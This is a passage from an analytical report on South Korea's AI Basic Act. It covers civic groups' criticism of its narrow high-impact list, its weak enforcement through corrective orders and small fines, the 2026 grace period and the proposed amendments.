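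Lee Hae-min, who proposed the term "high-impact", said that it covers much the same sectors as "high-risk" but reflects a different philosophy. In Lee's view, a law about risk tends to put duties on companies and protect users, and can leave out the people a system affects. Lee gave the example of a celebrity whose voice a company uses to train a voice model. This is a poor example for the Act as passed, because imitating voices is not a listed area, so the model would normally not be high-impact. The Act's separate definition of affected persons serves Lee's purpose better than the term "high-impact" does.

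The list is narrow, as Jinbonet said. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes that most providers of AI systems fall outside the regulation. Some entries on the list are also vague, as the companies said. A more detailed list would help with both problems, because it could add emotion recognition and make it clearer to companies whether their products are covered. CCIA and the signatories would still disagree about how long the list should be.

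### What the enforcement decree did

MSIT could have addressed many of these objections in the decree, because the Act lets it add high-impact areas. It opened a draft for public comment from 12 November to 22 December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The NHRCK responded on 21 December, and civic groups summarised its recommendations in a joint statement of 29 December, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations* (2025).

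The commission found that the draft did not specify any high-impact areas. It wanted the decree to define them concretely and to include, at a minimum, systems that other countries ban, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. This request was more modest than the signatories' call for bans, because employers could still use the tools if they met the duties for high-impact AI. The commission also asked for safeguards for job applicants, patients and loan applicants, because the draft's duties for high-impact AI did not provide for people affected by these systems.

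On defence, the draft let the head of the National Intelligence Service, the defence minister and the commissioner general of the police designate exempt systems. The commission considered this power arbitrary and too broad, and wanted the National AI Strategy Committee to deliberate on each exemption. If the commissioner general designated the predictive cameras that worried Oh as national security systems, even the uses that the list does cover could fall outside the Act.

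The commission proposed lowering the threshold for the largest models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, because no system in Korea had reached the higher figure. Foreign models might still reach it, and Chambers explains that the Act applies to activities abroad that affect the Korean market or users. The higher threshold therefore favors Korean developers over the largest foreign ones. The commission also recommended stricter record-keeping and impact assessments, fewer exceptions to investigations, and a place for human rights experts on the strategy committee.

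All four signatories of the October 2024 opinion, including Jinbonet under its new name, backed the joint statement, as did trade unions, consumer groups and others. The groups said the draft had relaxed the responsibilities of public bodies and companies beyond what the Act allowed. They also suspected that an explanatory session MSIT held on 24 December, two days after the comment period closed, was mainly for industry. They had no direct evidence for this and acknowledged that the session's content was not public.

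The government issued the final decree on 21 January 2026, a month after the commission's recommendations, and kept the threshold of 10²⁶. Neither Shin & Kim's note nor DLA Piper's guide, which covers the July 2026 amendments, mentions any new high-impact area. When the Act took effect, Bizhankook's *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect* reported that the criteria for high-impact AI were still open to interpretation.

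A bill proposed in 2026 would add AI that manages workers to the list. The signatories had already proposed in October 2024 that the list cover promotion, dismissal, performance reviews and task allocation as well as hiring. The addition would probably cover an employer's use of an emotion-recognition tool to rate staff, but not a shop's use of the same tool on its customers.

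## Why did Jinbonet say the Act would be hard to enforce?

Jinbonet argued that the Act leaves unclear who owes duties to whom, describes those duties loosely, and allows fines for neglecting most of them only after a company ignores an order from MSIT. The last point is accurate for the main duties on high-impact AI, but MSIT can fine a company without first issuing an order if it fails to tell users in advance that a product runs on such AI. MSIT has also postponed nearly all investigations and fines until at least January 2027.

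### Developer, hospital and patient

The hospital example in the October 2024 opinion shows why the definitions matter. Most of the bills defined an operator as anyone doing business related to the AI industry, and a user as anyone who receives an AI product or service. The hospital fits both definitions because it receives the software from the developer and uses it to treat people. If it is a user, it has no duties to the patient under the law, and any rights the law gives users belong to the hospital.

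People may also not know they have been affected. The signatories pointed out that when police use AI to profile a suspect, the suspect may never find out, and so cannot object.

The Act is clearer than most of the bills because it divides AI business operators into developers and companies that use a developer's AI in their own products or services, often called deployers. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a note on the Act and the content industry, gives examples. OpenAI and the Korean internet company Naver are developers, and Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on AI models, may be a deployer. Someone who makes a video with OpenAI's Sora is only a user.

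A hospital could be either an operator or a user. It resembles Wrtn, an operator, if it offers patients an AI diagnosis as a service, but it resembles the video-maker, a user, if a doctor treats the software's result as one input to their own work. Article 31 requires operators to notify users in advance. If the hospital is the user, the developer can meet this duty by telling the hospital, and the patient may not be told. The Act's separate definition of affected persons does not solve this, because the duty to give notice refers to users.

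The Act's distinction between developers and deployers also has less effect than it might, since its obligations apply to both regardless of role, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. With medical software, for example, the developer cannot supervise how doctors use it on a ward, and the hospital cannot check data it has never seen. The signatories had praised Hwang Hee's bill for giving developers and deployers separate duties.

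### What operators of high-impact AI must do

Under Article 34, companies that offer high-impact AI, or products and services that use it, must:

- set up and run a risk management plan
- set up a plan for explaining the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, as far as is technically possible
- set up measures to protect users
- make sure that people oversee the system
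- keep documents showing what they have done to make the system safe and reliable
- meet any further requirements that the national AI committee sets

This closely resembles the list in Jung Jeom-sik's bill, which the signatories had already criticised as thin. The bill required explanations only where technically possible, so they asked who would be responsible for an important decision if the system behind it could not be explained. They also could not tell whether "user protection" meant protecting the hospital or the patient.

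They proposed ten additional duties, five for developers and five for deployers.

| Duty the signatories wanted | Who would bear it | Closest duty in Article 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents and logs for tracing faults | Developer | Keep documents on safety measures |
| Check that training data is suitable | Developer | Explain the training data in outline |
| Give deployers adequate information | Developer | None by name |
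| Protect the system against cyberattacks | Developer | Risk management, in general terms |
| Make the system accessible to disabled people | Developer | None by name |
| Follow the developer's instructions | Deployer | None by name |
| Monitor the system continuously | Deployer | Human oversight |
| Manage input data properly | Deployer | None by name |
| Report accidents to the developer and the supervisory authority | Deployer | None by name |
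| Notify people whom the AI judges or affects, or explain the decision to them | Deployer | A plan for explaining results |

The missing logs and accident reports matter most for enforcement. If diagnostic software misses a tumour, a log could show what the software did with that patient's scan, while a document describing the company's safety measures may not. And if the hospital does not have to report the mistake, MSIT may never learn of it. The signatories also supported an emergency stop function, which Cho In-cheol's bill contained, but thought only high-risk AI needed one.

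MSIT has since published guidelines on operators' responsibilities. These can help companies that want to comply, but they do not by themselves create legal duties. The Act's duties may also apply to few companies at present. According to the news service AJP, the government said that only self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above, which it described as fully autonomous, currently meet the high-impact threshold. That is much narrower than the list in Article 2, which includes medical devices, hiring and loans.

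### From a complaint to a fine

Suppose a company sells hospitals a diagnostic tool that counts as high-impact AI, but has no risk management plan. Enforcement would proceed as follows:

1. A patient or someone else with a stake in the matter reports the company, or MSIT discovers the problem itself.
2. Under Article 40, MSIT demands documents from the company or sends officials to inspect its records.
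3. If MSIT confirms the violation, it can issue a corrective order, telling the company to stop or fix it.
4. If the company obeys, it pays no fine for having lacked the plan.
5. If the company ignores the order, MSIT can fine it up to 30 million won, about US$21,000.

Chang and colleagues welcomed the Assembly's decisions to give affected people and other stakeholders the right to file reports and complaints, and to give MSIT new powers to investigate and issue corrective orders. But they objected that operators of high-impact AI face "no direct penalties" for breaching their duties, since MSIT can fine a company only for disobeying an order.

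That is true of the duties in Article 34, but not of everything a high-impact operator must do. Article 43 also lets MSIT fine a company for failing to give users advance notice, including notice that a product uses high-impact AI, and for failing to appoint a domestic representative where the Act requires one. Shin & Kim distinguish the duty of advance notice from the duty to label AI-generated content, where a company that fails to comply first receives a corrective order. The law firm Cooley, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act: Overview and Key Takeaways* (2026), also lists refusing an inspection as a ground for a fine, but the Future of Privacy Forum and Bae, Kim & Lee do not.

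The odd result is that a company that forgets to tell hospitals its product uses high-impact AI can be fined immediately, while a company that gives notice but never assesses the product's risks gets a chance to correct itself first.

The maximum fine under South Korea's Act is 30 million won, while the EU's ceiling for prohibited practices is 7% of turnover. For a company with annual turnover of 1 trillion won, 7% would be 70 billion won, more than 2,300 times the Korean maximum. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the EU sets lower ceilings for other violations and South Korea's Act has no prohibited practices. But even a much lower percentage of a large company's turnover would be far more than 30 million won.

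A corrective order can hurt a company more than the fine. Cooley notes that MSIT can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, and the company could lose customers and revenue as a result. This gives MSIT influence over companies that intend to obey, but less over a profitable company that would rather pay 30 million won than change its product.

The Act may be especially hard to enforce against foreign companies. According to the US International Trade Administration, they may need a representative in South Korea if they had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won or AI revenue of at least 10 billion won in the previous year, or if they average at least a million daily users in the country. A smaller foreign company may also need one if MSIT has already fined it for ignoring an order, but MSIT would then have to fine the company before it had the representative meant to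 make it easier to reach.

### Why not fine companies directly?

None of the 11 bills penalised neglecting the duties over high-risk AI, though two penalised misusing the name of the planned AI policy centre. Three others let the minister recommend that operators comply. The signatories called this positive but limited without a penalty.

MSIT answered that penalties required social consensus. The signatories asked in reply whether the law's other provisions needed no consensus. But they conceded that a penalty is hard to justify when the duty itself is vague. It would be unfair to fine a company for inadequate "user protection" if it could not have known what that meant. They proposed that the Assembly write specific duties and penalties together, even if this took longer.

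Giving companies a chance to correct violations before fining them is a reasonable way to enforce new and loosely worded duties, and it gives them a reason to cooperate with investigators. The argument is much weaker when a duty is clear. For instance, investigators can easily establish whether a company has kept a required document, so the Assembly could have attached a direct fine to that duty.

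### The grace period

When MSIT released the draft enforcement decree in November 2025, it said it would not impose administrative fines for at least a year after the Act took effect, and would help companies comply in the meantime. The grace period therefore cannot end before 22 January 2027, and MSIT has not announced an end date.

The delay also covers most investigations. The day before the Act took effect, Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported that MSIT would investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. The International Trade Administration also says investigations and fines are generally deferred, with exceptions.

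These exceptions would cover a fatal error by a diagnostic tool, provided someone traced the death to the tool. They are much less useful when the harm is hidden. A hiring tool that gives older applicants lower scores may violate their rights, but an applicant sees only a rejection, and MSIT might have to investigate before it could tell that there was a violation. The signatories had asked how the state would find harm that is hidden because AI is opaque, and the grace period does not resolve this because it reserves investigations for serious cases that are already known.

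Companies had pressed for limits on investigations well before the Act took effect. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported concern that a single investigation could cripple a start-up, and the government said it might add exceptions through the enforcement decree. That fear is understandable, since an investigation takes staff time and may worry investors even if it finds nothing. The paper's headline also noted that the exceptions had no clear criteria, which would leave companies and complainants unsure when MSIT would act. The NHRCK later asked for fewer exceptions.

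### Assessments, certificates and explanations

Jinbonet also objected to three parts of the Act that could prevent harm or help people respond to it but depend largely on companies' goodwill.

Under Article 35, operators need only "make efforts" to assess how high-impact AI affects fundamental rights. Lee Hoon-ki's bill had the same weakness, so the signatories wanted assessments made compulsory. The Act does require public bodies to give priority to assessed products when they buy high-impact AI. This gives a company selling diagnostic software to public hospitals a commercial reason to carry out an assessment, but gives none to a company that sells hiring software only to private employers. Chang and colleagues also complained that MSIT had ignored the assessment tool the NHRCK released in May 2024. MSIT has since published its own impact assessment guideline.

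The Act lets MSIT support private bodies that verify and certify AI on a voluntary basis. The signatories thought certification could be a useful way for companies to prove that they obey the law, but only if the law stated operators' duties precisely and the supervisory authority chose competent certifiers and kept checking their work. They pointed out that South Korea already had certification systems for information security and privacy. Without precise duties, a hospital can learn little from a certificate about whether a product complies with the law.

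Article 3 sets out the principle that people affected by an AI system's decision should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of it, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. Chang and colleagues welcomed this but found no specific rights or remedies to support it. Under Hwang's bill, users could also have refused a high-risk AI service, requested related material, and asked for an order if the company would not provide it. The signatories wanted to extend such rights to everyone an AI system affects. They cited the EU's AI Act, which lets people complain to a supervisory authority and gives those affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation.

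AJP reports that the Act creates a right to explanation, but that industry groups call it largely symbolic because only a handful of companies in the world can interpret complex AI reasoning. Jinbonet also doubts that the provision will achieve much, but for different reasons. A useful remedy is still possible despite the technical problem. Even if nobody can explain exactly why a model rejected a loan application, a bank can say what information it used and have an employee reconsider the case.

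Privacy law fills part of the gap. Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act lets people refuse or demand an explanation of a decision that a fully automated system made using their personal information, if the decision significantly affects their rights or obligations. But a doctor normally reviews an AI diagnosis, so the decision is not fully automated. Chang and colleagues describe a Serbian welfare system whose data social workers also had to review. A woman lost her benefits after the system counted about 170 euros in donations for her daughter's funeral as regular income. Human involvement did not prevent the mistake, and in South Korea it could put a similar case outside Article 37-2.

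### Are the duties already too heavy?

MSIT and industry groups consider overregulation the more serious risk. MSIT continues to promote "minimum regulation". Bae, Kim & Lee describe the draft decree, which followed more than 70 consultations with industry and civic groups, as an attempt to minimise burdens on companies.

The Business Software Alliance, an international trade group, called the Act an important step in its October 2025 submission to MSIT. But it said companies had worried that the duties on AI business operators would hamper innovation and discourage investment. In a second submission that December, it said some of its concerns remained unresolved and commented on duties the draft decree had added. CCIA also asked MSIT to address serious concerns about the transparency and impact assessment requirements.

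In the Korean version of its report, ITIF argues that computation thresholds, labelling and the designation of high-impact AI create paperwork without making companies truly accountable. The signatories had also called the proposed duties ineffective, but they wanted specific duties with penalties, while ITIF wants narrower definitions and less rigid regulatory triggers.

The Act's burden on most companies is probably modest today, given the grace period and the government's narrow reading of high-impact AI. Small companies still have to work out whether the Act applies to them, and a start-up has fewer lawyers to do this than Naver. The weak penalties also let a competitor neglect many of the duties and wait for an order, while conscientious companies still pay to meet them. Clearer duties would reduce the cost of compliance, and direct fines would reduce the competitor's advantage.

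### The 2026 proposals

Two efforts to change the law concern these gaps. On 2 September 2026, Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and 11 other lawmakers proposed a separate law on citizens' rights and AI in public services, according to ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화* (2026). It would give everyone the right to have an AI system's judgment explained, to object to it and have it reviewed, and to seek redress for harm. A dedicated subcommittee would investigate violations of these rights and issue corrective orders.

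If AI wrongly excluded someone from welfare, the bill would give them much of what the signatories asked for. It is less certain to help someone rejected by a private employer's software, because it is a special law centred on public services, although it lists labour and finance among its fields. The bill also faces a political obstacle because the National AI Strategy Committee, in its November framework, prefers amending existing laws to passing new ones. Supporters may therefore have a better chance if they move the rights into the AI Basic Act.

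In late March, two months after the Act took effect, MSIT set up its own study group of about 50 people to work on amendments, with separate divisions for academic and legal experts, industry and civil society. ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (2026) reports that in September a smaller team began turning the group's discussions into draft articles. The team is also considering the amendment bills already before the Assembly, AI agents, and physical AI such as robots. An earlier ZDNet Korea headline listed deployers among the subjects for revision, so the hospital's position may become clearer.

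The National Information Society Agency, a public body that supports the drafting team, said the team might write alternative versions of any article on which the divisions disagree sharply. A proposal for direct fines could therefore reach MSIT even if industry opposes it. As of 23 September, the ministry planned to consult other government bodies on the results and pursue changes in the fourth quarter of 2026.
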